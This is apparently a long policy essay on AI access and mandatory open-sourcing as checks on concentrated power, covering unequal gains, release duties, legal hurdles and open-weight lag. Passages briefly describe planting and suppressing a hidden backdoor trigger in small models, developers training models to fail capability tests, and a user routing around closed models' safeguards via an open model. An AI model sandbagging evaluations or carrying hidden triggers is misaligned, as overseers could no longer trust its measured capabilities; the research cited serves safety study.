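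Access to AI widened the gap between stronger and weaker small-business owners in one experiment. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues report a five-month experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, some of whom got a business adviser built on GPT-4. The adviser had no clear effect on average revenue or profit, but owners who had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with it, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but differed in which advice they followed.

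Stronger pupils also gained more in Sierra Leone. Google and Fab AI estimate that the benefit grew by 0.195 standard deviations (SD) for each SD of prior mathematical skill. A pupil one SD above the average would gain about 0.45 SD, and a pupil one SD below it only about 0.06. KIRO 7's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* describes a Turkish trial in which some of the 193 teachers received an AI assistant for preparing lessons. Achievement did not change on average, but it fell among pupils whose teachers had weaker results before the trial.

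One possible explanation for these results is that AI helps weaker users most when it answers a narrow question well, and helps stronger users most when they have to judge what to ask or which suggestion to act on. Nobody has tested this explanation across these studies, which differ in many other ways. If it is right, it weakens the case that equal access would equalise power, because fighting an eviction or organising a campaign is more like running a small business in Kenya than like answering routine questions about refunds.

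People also differ in how much they use AI. Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people who used a generative AI product in a given period, using data from its own software adjusted for its market share. The figures below come from its *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) and *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026). "Global North" broadly means the rich countries.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap (percentage points) | Ratio |
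|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |

Measured in percentage points, AI adoption grew nearly twice as fast in the North as in the South in late 2025, as Microsoft says. But each region's adoption rate rose by just under 8% of its previous level, so the South did not fall behind proportionally until early 2026, and then only slightly. National wealth does not fully explain differences in adoption, which was 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates but only 31.3% in the United States.

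Data on Anthropic's Claude models also show a widening gap between countries. In Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), the 20 countries with the heaviest use per person account for 48% of population-adjusted use, up from 45%. Use per person is converging across American states, however, and Anthropic's *Economic Index January 2026 report* (2026) calculated that it could be equal in two to five years if the trend continued. State averages can converge even when rich and poor neighbourhoods do not. Frazier, who proposed the Token Floor, cites newspaper reporting that people in affluent American areas use AI more. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) objects that the January data do not support a headline about AI deepening inequality between countries. Figures on use alone could not establish that, because they don't measure what people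 gain from AI. But early users may keep their lead if skill with AI comes from practice, a possibility The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* raises based on the March report.

A defender of universal access can accept nearly all of this. The alternative is a market in which people get as much AI as they can pay for, and equal access could leave a smaller gap than that market would, even if stronger users still benefit more. Some causes of uneven use are also fixable. Microsoft attributes part of the recent growth in use in Asia to models that handle Asian languages better. I am less confident that low take-up can be fixed, because the evidence on that is discouraging.

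*Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials in American primary schools in which nearly half of the pupils who had time set aside for an AI reading platform never opened it. Adding human tutors to encourage pupils raised engagement by 71–80%, but use stayed low and achievement did not improve.

### From capability to power

Many of the things people want from power are positional goods, which are valuable because other people have less of them. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term in the 1970s. Examples include a place at the front of a queue and the better lawyer in a lawsuit. A vaccine is mostly not a positional good, because it protects a person just as well when the neighbours have it too.

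A simple model of contests shows how equal access affects a positional good. In this model, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined strength. A tenant with a strength of 1 who faces a landlord with a strength of 4 has a 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, chance of winning.

- If AI doubles both sides' strength, the tenant's chance is 2/(2 + 8), which is still 20%.
- If AI adds 3 units to each side, it is 4/(4 + 7), or about 36%.
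- If the landlord can buy more AI and gains 12 units to the tenant's 3, it is 4/(4 + 16), and the tenant is back at 20%.

Equal access therefore helps the weaker side if AI adds a similar amount to everyone, but not if it multiplies what people already have. The evidence on who gains most from AI can help show which is closer to the truth.

Frazier makes the best case for the tenant. Landlords usually have lawyers and tenants usually don't, so AI gives the tenant legal help they didn't have but only makes the landlord's cheaper. Frazier cites a study by the Stanford law professor Julian Nyarko in which law professors preferred AI answers to complex legal questions over their colleagues' answers 75% of the time. An eviction case also involves a limited number of facts and laws, so beyond some point extra AI is of little use to the landlord.

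Lobbying, elections and competition between firms have no such limit. A company that can pay for another thousand agents can always find another regulation to contest or another market to enter. Some political tools may lose their value when everyone has them. A well-argued letter to a member of Congress has influence partly because few people write one. If AI lets every constituent send ten, the member's staff will stop reading them closely.

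Some capabilities are useful regardless of what anyone else can do. For example, someone who understands a contract or knows which benefits to claim is harder to exploit. Access to AI could therefore protect many people from small abuses of power while leaving the largest actors as strong as before.

At work, an AI tool that helps an employee may also help the employer do without them. Suppose a support worker resolves 100 issues a week alone and 115 with an AI assistant. If the worker quits and the AI can't resolve any issues by itself, the employer loses all 115. If the AI can resolve 100 by itself, the employer loses only 15. The worker is equally productive in both cases, but threatening to quit gives them much less bargaining power in the second. A better AI subscription would not restore that power, because the employer has the same AI.

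Payroll records suggest that something like this may already be happening to young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in relative terms in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment of experienced workers held steady or grew, as The Decoder's *AI tools like ChatGPT sharply reduce jobs for young workers* also reports. The data run only to July 2025, and the researchers could not assign AI to occupations at random, so other causes may have contributed. These results are compatible with the customer-support study, also co-written by Brynjolfsson, in which novices gained the most. Even if AI helps novices perform like experienced workers, firms that already have experienced staff may use it to manage without novices.

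Defenders of access can reply that if AI lets three people do the work of thirty, three employees can leave and compete with their old firm, and that option gives them leverage even if they stay. This is plausible for skilled staff in businesses that need little capital. It offers less to a warehouse worker, and the Kenyan results suggest that an AI adviser does not turn everyone into a successful entrepreneur. People would also keep their votes regardless of the value of their labour, but that power does not come from access to AI.

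### Whether the access would last

Access to AI matters most as a check on power during a conflict, which is also when the supplier has the strongest reason to cut it off. How much a person would lose depends on what they had been using AI for. The tutoring trials tested pupils without AI, so any gains would last after they lost access. A support worker who depends on suggested replies would immediately lose most of the benefit, apart from any skills they had picked up.

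A provider can change what users are able to do without closing their accounts, by lowering usage limits or replacing the model. Google updated Gemini during the Sierra Leone trial, so pupils spent the last three weeks with a different model. The new model was better, but the schools would have had no more say over a change for the worse. Stead and Hobbs warn that societies could come to depend on AI because the alternatives have disappeared, and that whoever controls indispensable AI infrastructure could then dictate terms and resist regulation. Universal access could increase this dependence by encouraging everyone to reorganise their work around AI.

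Some access requires permission as well as payment. A developer or government may restrict certain capabilities to users it has approved. Such limits can prevent serious misuse, but they also let whoever grants approval control who can use those capabilities. For example, an opposition party or a strike committee might have its approval reviewed just when it needs the tools.

The best safeguard against losing access is to have more than one source of it. Under Frazier's plan, people could take their allowance to any certified provider, and a law could add a notice period and a right of appeal. People could also fall back on downloaded models, which would be a few months behind the best on sale. Together, these measures would work well in an ordinary dispute between a customer and one company. They would do less against a government that could instruct every certified provider at once, and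 very little against a ruler who had stopped obeying the courts. Owning part of the company, which is a different remedy from access, would be harder to revoke than an account.

Even permanent access would cover only the models that developers chose to offer. A developer has each new model before its customers do and, unless a law prevents it, can keep the model to itself indefinitely. It may have a good reason, such as a worry that the model is unsafe to release, and still gain a great deal of power by being the only one to use it. Extending the right of access to internal models would close this gap, but it could also give people systems that their developers did not yet know how to control.

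Even a generous sharing scheme could leave a large inequality. Suppose the law made the imaginary firm give half of its million chips to the public, divided equally among the 340 million people in the United States. Those 500,000 chips supply 720 million chip-minutes a day (500,000 × 24 × 60), so each person would get about two minutes and seven seconds a day on one chip. The firm would keep the other 500,000 running full time.

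If one chip can run 20 agents at once (an assumed figure), a person's share would run one agent for about 42 minutes a day, which is enough to be useful. The firm's half would run ten million agents around the clock, using an internal model six months ahead of the public one, and all of them would work on whatever the founder chose.

Even if a million people pooled their shares, they would have about 1,470 chips, enough to run roughly 29,000 agents around the clock. The firm would have 340 times as many, and its founder would not have to persuade a million people to contribute.

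## Mandatory open-sourcing: what developers would have to release

If the public got half of the imaginary firm's chips, outsiders could still run only the models the firm chose to offer. A release mandate would make the firm hand over something it would rather keep. Supporters disagree about what it should have to release. The weights would be far more useful to an outsider than a summary of the training data.

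A law that only told developers to "open" their models would let them choose the least demanding interpretation. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) divide an AI system into eight components, each of which can be more or less open: compute, data, source code, weights, system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to its model), operational controls and records, the applications built on top, and the people who do the work. They complain that policymakers mostly discuss the weights. The US government's AI Action Plan treats "open source" and "open weight" as the same thing.

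### A ladder of duties

The duties below run from weakest to strongest.

| Duty on the developer | What an outsider could newly do | What the developer would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Publish information | Compare models by how developers made them, and challenge false statements | The model and all control over it |
| Interoperability | Move their data and settings to a rival service, or connect a rival's product | The model, its price and the choice of customers |
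| Non-discriminatory paid access | Build a competing product on the model without being refused or charged more than others | The weights and the general level of prices |
| Release a small related model | Take apart, alter and experiment on a close relative of the frontier model | The frontier model |
| Release weights after a delay | Run and modify a former frontier model in private, and keep it for good | Its lead during the delay |
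| Release weights at launch | Run or sell the current model from the first day | Internal models and training methods |
| Release weights, code and data | Rebuild the model and trace its behaviour to its training | Chips, staff and unfinished work |

The only release requirement common in law is to publish information about a model, which is not enough to run it. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to post a summary of their training data that covers at least 12 topics, such as who owns the data and whether it includes personal information. The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation and training-data summaries for general-purpose models (*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, 2026).

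A duty to sell access on equal terms could achieve more than its low place on the ladder suggests if it covered every model that the developer's own staff used. The imaginary firm would have to sell access to its internal model as soon as it put the model to work, so it would lose its six-month lead without anyone publishing weights. But developers need to test models before selling them, so the law would have to exempt testing. That exemption would give the firm a reason to classify other internal uses as testing.

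Some developers already release weights voluntarily, though seldom those of their best models. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) finds that firms with cutting-edge closed models release older or lighter versions, or delay release, and that few publish their full training data. For example, OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss two days before the more capable GPT-5, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). Licences for released models may also forbid using the model's output to train another model, or require approval for commercial use. A mandate would therefore need to specify the licence terms as well as what must be released.

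The length of a compulsory delay matters a great deal, because the best open-weight models are only about four months behind the best models on sale. Today, the best model outsiders can get with open weights is ten months behind the one the imaginary firm's staff use. Releasing the weights of the firm's public model at launch would cut that gap to six months, and releasing them three months later would cut it to nine. If the firm released them after a year, free alternatives would have overtaken the model eight months earlier. Longer delays could still serve as insurance, since the developers of today's open-weight models are free to stop releasing them.

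Release at launch would also let any company with enough chips sell the same model that day, and competition would push the price towards the cost of running it. The developer would struggle to recover its training costs. It could avoid this competition by never launching its best models.

Releasing the data is harder still, because developers often have no right to publish it. Training data can include copyrighted books and people's personal details, so a law would have to create exceptions or accept a description of the data instead. Even with the data, few outsiders could afford to rebuild a frontier model. Nobel and colleagues argue more generally that one closed bottleneck, such as compute, can sharply limit what openness elsewhere achieves.

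### Small "analog" models

The most detailed proposal for a mandate, *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025), would require developers to release a small model related to their frontier model. The aim is for outside researchers to develop safety methods on the small model that the developer can then apply to the large one.

One to three months after releasing a frontier model, a laboratory would have to release a smaller analog of it. The analog would have a similar design and be trained on the same data with the same objectives. It would then go through distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. It would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters (roughly, weights) as the frontier model. A model with a trillion parameters would need an analog with 5 to 50 billion, which a university could easily run.

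The laboratory would publish the analog's weights, a document on its design and intended uses, a general description of the data, and the training scripts or equivalent documentation. Before publishing, it would have to check that the analog did not make the frontier model easier to misuse. The licence would be permissive, though it could rule out certain uses, such as military ones. Regulators could fine a laboratory that failed to comply, suspend its future releases or publicise the failure. The scheme would be voluntary for the first year and compulsory after that.

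The case for the mandate depends on whether methods found on small models work on large ones. In one experiment, led by one of the paper's authors, researchers planted a hidden trigger in a model with 500 million parameters. They suppressed the model's response to the trigger with a steering vector (a set of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity). Translated versions of the vector cut the response rate from nearly 100% to under 5% in models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Another team moved steering vectors from models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion, where they had much the same effects as vectors made for that model.

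These are good results, but the larger models were at most eight times the size of the smaller ones, while under the mandate the frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. Upadhyay and colleagues also cite an OpenAI experiment in which a GPT-2-level model supervised the training of GPT-4, and they put the recovered performance at over 90%. OpenAI described the result more modestly, saying that GPT-4 came close to the level of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on language tasks. Upadhyay and colleagues accept that research on transfer is young and that some behaviour may appear only in frontier models. They also worry that their mandate could distract from other safety policies.

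The paper estimates that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, including $70,053 for 5,700 chip-hours of basic training. That looks much too low. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token of text. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 could process only about 170 billion tokens in 5,700 hours, whereas Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. If "the same data" means a similar amount, basic training alone would cost about $6 million at the paper's prices. A frontier developer could still easily afford that, so cost is not a serious objection to the proposal.

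Two features make the design a weak check on concentrated power. Upadhyay and colleagues want the analog to be too limited to compete with the frontier model, which protects the developer's advantage as well as its revenue. The duty also starts only when a laboratory deploys a frontier model, so the imaginary firm would not have to release an analog of a model it used only internally. Outsiders could better scrutinise the firm's products, but they would not gain anything like its capability.

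### A tax on secrecy

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, would make secrecy expensive but would not ban it. In his essay *Balance of Power* (December 2025), he worries that companies can sell a product to everyone while keeping control of the technology inside it. He favours policies that spread technology, and cites the EU's rule that devices must use the common USB-C charging port as an existing example.

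His new proposal is to tax products according to how proprietary they are. It is modelled on the EU's carbon border charge, which taxes certain imports for the emissions from making them. The proposed tax would fall to zero if the maker shared the technology, for example by open-sourcing it.

Suppose the imaginary firm sells $100 billion of AI services a year and the tax rate for a fully secret product is 20%, so it would owe $20 billion a year. The firm would publish its weights if that would cost it $10 billion in lost profit, but it would pay the tax and keep them secret if publishing would cost $30 billion. Unless the rate were very high, firms would therefore tend to publish only the secrets that are worth least to them. The tax would at least raise money from the secrets they kept, which a government could spend on access.

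An official would also have to measure how proprietary each product is. A firm might publish its weights and keep its data secret, or do the reverse, and Nobel and colleagues list eight components, so the official would have to score many possible combinations. A tax on products would also miss an internal model, since the firm doesn't sell it. The government could try to tax everything the firm made using that model, but it would then need to know a great deal about how the firm works.

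### Copyleft and compulsory licences

Copyleft has a similar aim but works through private licences. Under a permissive licence, a company can improve free software and keep the improved version secret. A copyleft licence, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Buterin used to prefer permissive licences but changed his mind in July 2025. He argued that the crypto industry had become so competitive that it needed a sharing requirement to keep improved versions public, according to The Block's *Ethereum co-creator Vitalik Buterin advocates for 'copyleft' software publishing* (2025).

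Copyleft fits AI models badly because it depends on copyright. Courts accept that source code can be copyrighted, but copyright requires a human author, and a computer sets a model's weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that weights are probably not copyrightable, though there is no settled precedent. Without copyright, the licence may bind only people who agreed to it, so somebody who obtained the weights elsewhere might be able to ignore it. The GPL's sharing duty also applies only to those who distribute copies, so a company that improved a model and sold access through its own servers would not have to release its improvements.

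A legislature could avoid these problems by writing the sharing rule into a statute, but the rule would still not apply to a firm that trained its models from scratch, as the imaginary firm does. It could also hinder safety efforts, since copyleft licences forbid people who adapt a work from adding restrictions, including bans on dangerous uses.

Buchanan and colleagues chose compulsory licensing for innovations that spread too slowly. A compulsory licence would apply even to a firm that had not used anyone else's work. The licensees, or taxpayers, would pay for it. The licence could be limited to, for example, three rival companies and ten universities, all required to keep the file secure, so the firm would not have to publish it.

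The difficulty is the price, because the usual patent royalty of 2–5% would be far too low if licensees could take most of the developer's customers. Suppose that licensing its newest model to anyone cut the imaginary firm's value by 5%. Full compensation would be $100 billion, or about a year and a half of $20-a-month subscriptions for every American adult. A year-old model would have less commercial value, so compensation would be much lower, but licensing it would also do less to reduce the firm's lead.

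Buterin's essay also revives the idea of taxing intellectual property on a value the owner declares, which could help with valuation. In the usual version, the owner must sell to anyone who offers the declared price, so declaring too low a value is risky.

### Models trained on other people's work

Some people argue that the public should have the models because the public wrote the text they were trained on. Developers used an enormous amount of this writing, mostly without asking, and now charge for the result. Many people will find this unfair, but that doesn't mean the remedy is to publish the weights.

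Anyone may profit from works in the public domain without owing anything in return, as publishers do when they sell copies of Shakespeare. Living authors have a stronger complaint, but many of them would prefer payment. Requiring a developer to publish its weights would not pay those authors, and it would let more competitors use a model trained on their books. Programmers who released code under copyleft licences have the strongest claim to reciprocity because they made sharing a condition of use, but the law is unsettled on whether training a model triggers that condition.

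The public has a clearer claim to models it helped pay for. The Bayh–Dole Act of 1980 already gives US federal agencies a licence to use inventions that come from research they fund, and sometimes lets them make the owner license an invention to others. A similar rule for models would be easy to justify, but it would cover few frontier models because private investors pay for most of them.

### What would trigger the duty

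Legislators would also have to decide which developers and models the duty covers. Bills on transparency and safety contain several possible criteria. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a disclosure bill in the US House, would cover a model that poses significant risks to security, civil rights or public health, has more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, or took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train.

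**Training compute** is fairly easy to check because developers keep records of how they use their chips. But a fixed threshold goes out of date. At 40% of peak speed, a million H100s would do 10²⁶ calculations in about three days. A developer could stay below the threshold by training several specialised models instead of one general model, or by distilling a large model into a small one and counting only the small model's training.

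**Capability** is closer to what worries people about concentrated power. But if a high score on capability tests meant giving the model away, developers would want low scores. They could train a model to fail the tests or not try hard to get its best performance. Outside evaluators would need direct access to the model and would have to test it on tasks the developer had not seen.

A **revenue** threshold exempts small firms. The discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act puts binding requirements on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). The proposed AI Kill Switch Act combines a threshold of at least $500 million in annual AI revenue with one of over $100 million of computing power to develop the system (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI's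 Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'*). A firm could avoid a revenue threshold by moving a model into a subsidiary with few sales, unless the law counted the whole corporate group's revenue. A laboratory that sold nothing and used its models to trade shares might have no AI revenue.

If mandatory open-sourcing applied only to developers that receive public funding, and public funding meant research grants, a rich firm could avoid the requirement by declining them. A broader definition that included tax breaks, cheap electricity and government contracts would cover more firms, but many of them would have nothing to do with frontier AI.

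A release requirement based on user numbers has the most obvious gap, because an internal model has no outside users. To cover internal models, a law could require any corporate group with enough compute to register every large model it trains, whether or not it sells the model, and use independent tests to determine which ones the group must release.

Those tests would need a legal definition of "transformative" AI. The term usually means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which nobody could confirm until long after the change. A legislature could call a model transformative if, in at least ten of twenty broad occupations, it does at least half of a secret sample of paid tasks as well as a qualified professional and at lower cost. Independent assessors would judge the work without knowing who or what had produced it, and would replace the sample every year.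 Since a narrow model could also give its owner a large advantage, the definition might also cover any model that at least doubles the speed of its developer's AI research. Developers would have to submit a model for testing when they first used it for their own work.

The numbers in this definition are arbitrary, but an official could apply it before a transformation took place. A more basic problem is that the models meeting it would often be the riskiest to release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes almost the opposite rule, in which a developer may release weights only as far as it has shown that release is safe. It finds no commonly adopted standard for judging this.

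### Whether courts and treaties would allow it

American courts are already considering a much milder duty than open-sourcing. In December 2025, xAI (now SpaceXAI) sued to stop California from enforcing its AI training data transparency law, AB 2013. The company argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, compelled it to speak and was too vague. Sokhansanj (2026) writes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that the law is modest on its face, but the complaint previews constitutional arguments with wider importance.

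In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continued, PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports. xAI had described its supposed secrets too generally for the judge to assess them. OpenAI and Anthropic had posted their own summaries without apparent difficulty, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator*. But the judge saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on free speech grounds.

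A developer ordered to publish its weights would have a much better case, because it could say exactly what the secret was, how it had guarded the file and roughly what the file was worth. In a 1984 dispute over Monsanto's pesticide data, the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property for which the government must pay. It also held that a company had no such claim over data it had submitted knowing that the government might disclose them. A mandate would therefore be safer if it covered only models trained after it became law. That might still not be enough, because in 2015 the Court declined to treat permission to sell an ordinary product as a special benefit that could justify taking property in exchange.

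The free-speech reasoning that helped California would also be less useful for defending a mandate to release weights. The judge thought AB 2013 probably regulated commercial speech, which has weaker constitutional protection, because a data summary helps customers choose between models. Customers would learn almost nothing from looking at a trillion weights. A government would do better to argue that weights are a working part of a product and not speech at all, but that argument would make them look even more like property.

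Export controls are another obstacle, at least in the United States. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter covered any "foreign person" anywhere, including inside the United States, according to *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (Business Standard). *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably screen users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on June 30. *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (The Indian Express, 2026) calls them the first major use of US export law directly against AI models.

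Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the government's authority to do this is unsettled, partly because the weights stayed in the United States while people abroad used the models through online services. Publishing weights is a more familiar kind of export because it sends a file to anyone in the world who wants it. If one law required a developer to publish its weights and another forbade it to let foreigners have them, the developer could not obey both, and Congress would have to say which law took priority. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest enforcing their mandate through the Export Control Reform Act, but that act lets the government restrict transfers of technology, so it would be a strange basis for ordering a company to publish something.

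Trade agreements would mainly constrain countries that tried to force foreign developers to release their models. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada generally bars each country from demanding source code from another member's companies as a condition of selling software. The United States could still require its own developers to release source code, but Canada would have trouble requiring it of American developers. It is unclear whether model weights count as source code. World Trade Organization rules also require members to protect companies' confidential information against unfair commercial use. A foreign developer's government could invoke those rules against a compulsory licence.

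### No bill compels release

No legislature is known to be considering a bill that would force a developer to release a frontier model's weights. Broadband Breakfast wrote in June 2026 that the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would force leading laboratories to "open up their models". Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, later divided the draft into separate bills. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the one on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, would instead require developers to publish information about their models and their plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. The original draft would also have overridden state laws on how developers build AI, including AB 2013, for three years unless Congress renewed the provision.

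Other American bills also require only disclosure. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would have the same agency require details of a model's training data, purposes and computing power, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on 'black box' AI foundation models*.

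Several proposals would give the government power to keep models from the public. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department suspend a model's deployment in an emergency (Whitford, 2026, *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were discussing a power to block unsafe releases, subject to challenge in court. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut their models down, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. A developer that had published its weights could switch off its own servers but not anyone else's copy, so it would make little sense for Congress to pass both this bill and a release mandate without reconciling them.

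Open-weight models have political support, but their supporters in Washington mostly want the government to encourage open models rather than require them. A bill that advanced in Congress in September 2026 would promote the adoption of American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July letter, argues for open weights by pointing to the success of open-source software, which now supports most of the internet.

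The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act gives developers a small incentive to open their models, because it exempts "fully open-source" models from its disclosure rules. The strength of that incentive depends on how the term is defined. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), a game-theory study of how developers choose a level of openness under different rules, notes that laws define open source in different ways and that an earlier version of this bill did not define it at all. If publishing weights were enough, a developer could avoid the disclosure rules and still keep its training data secret. If the exemption also required releasing the data and code, few frontier developers would want it, since writing a report for the Federal Trade Commission would be a much smaller burden.

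## Whether released models disperse power

Supporters of open models argue that releasing a model's weights makes users less dependent on its developer. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's permission. Other companies can sell the same model or build on it, and their competition lowers prices. Once enough people have copies, no single firm can cut off everyone else's access. If they are right, developers lose much of their power over their customers, and people who could never have trained a model can decide for themselves how to use one.

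No law yet requires developers to release their models, so the evidence comes from models they chose to publish. It supports some parts of this argument much better than others.

### Using a model without permission

When hackers attacked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, it first tried using closed frontier models to help with its defence. Their safeguards blocked the requests, so it turned to GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. This account comes from @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), a Japanese article on work by the analyst firm RedMonk. It is a good example of the freedom that supporters of open models have in mind, though an attacker would have had the same freedom.

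Downloaded models also keep working during political disputes. When the US Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone in June 2026, nobody running downloaded weights lost access. Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that Washington's unpredictable approach to access was encouraging customers to adopt Chinese open-weight models.

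But some users who have the weights still need the developer's permission. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement before they use its Kimi K3 model commercially, as Willison (2026) notes. The threshold is $20 million in revenue over 12 months. Meta set a similar condition for its Muse Spark Open model, while DeepSeek's licences have no such limit, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. These terms hardly affect hobbyists, but they give the developer some control over whether the companies best able to compete with it can use the model commercially.

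Governments can also restrict the use of released models. In July 2026 the White House hinted that it might bar American companies from using Chinese models, and 235 companies eventually signed a letter opposing restrictions on open models. Most businesses would obey a ban, even though it would not delete copies already downloaded.

### How far behind the open models are

A downloaded model is a better check on a developer if it is nearly as good as what the developer sells. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a closed model on public sale first reached its score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grew because no better open model had appeared since. The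 best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

These figures are close to the four-month average gap that Epoch AI found for 2026. Epoch AI also put the average gap at eight points on its capability index, and compared that to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag is longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute had earlier estimated four to seven months for cyber capabilities, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026). Benchmarks may also overstate how capable open models are. Agent Arena scores models on how well they handle real users' long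 tasks. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro came first there among open-weight models but 13th overall.

Whether the gap between open and closed models is closing depends on the measure. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, compared the length of the tasks that models can complete and found that open models lag by 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It also found that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Epoch AI's figure for the average lag, however, rose from about three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, cautions in its report that the gap resets with every round of releases.

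All these comparisons use publicly available models. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released. A four-month lag also matters more when AI is improving faster, because a developer can gain more ability in that time.

### Who publishes the best models, and why

Nearly all of the largest and best open-weight models are Chinese, according to RedMonk, with a few American exceptions such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Training these models costs a great deal, but most of the publishers that give them away have something else to sell. Nvidia sells the chips that run models, Alibaba and Google sell cloud services, and IBM sells consulting. The Chinese government has made open models part of its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and supports several developers, partly through a state fund of about $8 billion.

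American limits on chip exports, introduced in 2022, give Chinese developers another reason to publish their models' weights. These developers have few chips, and they can't use the same ones to serve customers and train the next model at the same time. If Moonshot publishes its weights, foreign companies can run the model on their own chips. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, this extends Moonshot's influence even when it lacks the hardware to serve every user itself.

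The export controls that encourage Chinese laboratories to publish also limit how many experiments and large training runs they can do, which makes it harder for them to catch up. American agencies alleged in September 2026 that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 partly by distillation from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Mozilla's report describes the claim as "asserted, and unshown". If developers of open models do rely heavily on copying closed ones, they will find it easier to follow the leading closed models than to overtake them.

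Developers can also change their minds about releasing weights. OpenAI published GPT-2, kept GPT-3 closed and returned to open weights with gpt-oss. Meta built its reputation in AI on the open Llama models, then kept Muse Spark closed. In October 2026 it partly reversed that decision and released Muse Spark Open, as Chen (2026) reports in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*. Alibaba published a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under a permissive licence but restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version. RedMonk finds that developers are waiting longer to publish a model's weights after announcing it, increasingly for commercial reasons.

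Supporters of a mandate can best answer the claim that voluntary openness is enough by pointing out that publishers could stop releasing models. If they all did, existing copies would survive but would soon be out of date. A mandate would also apply to the developers with the best models, who now publish least.

### Competition and prices

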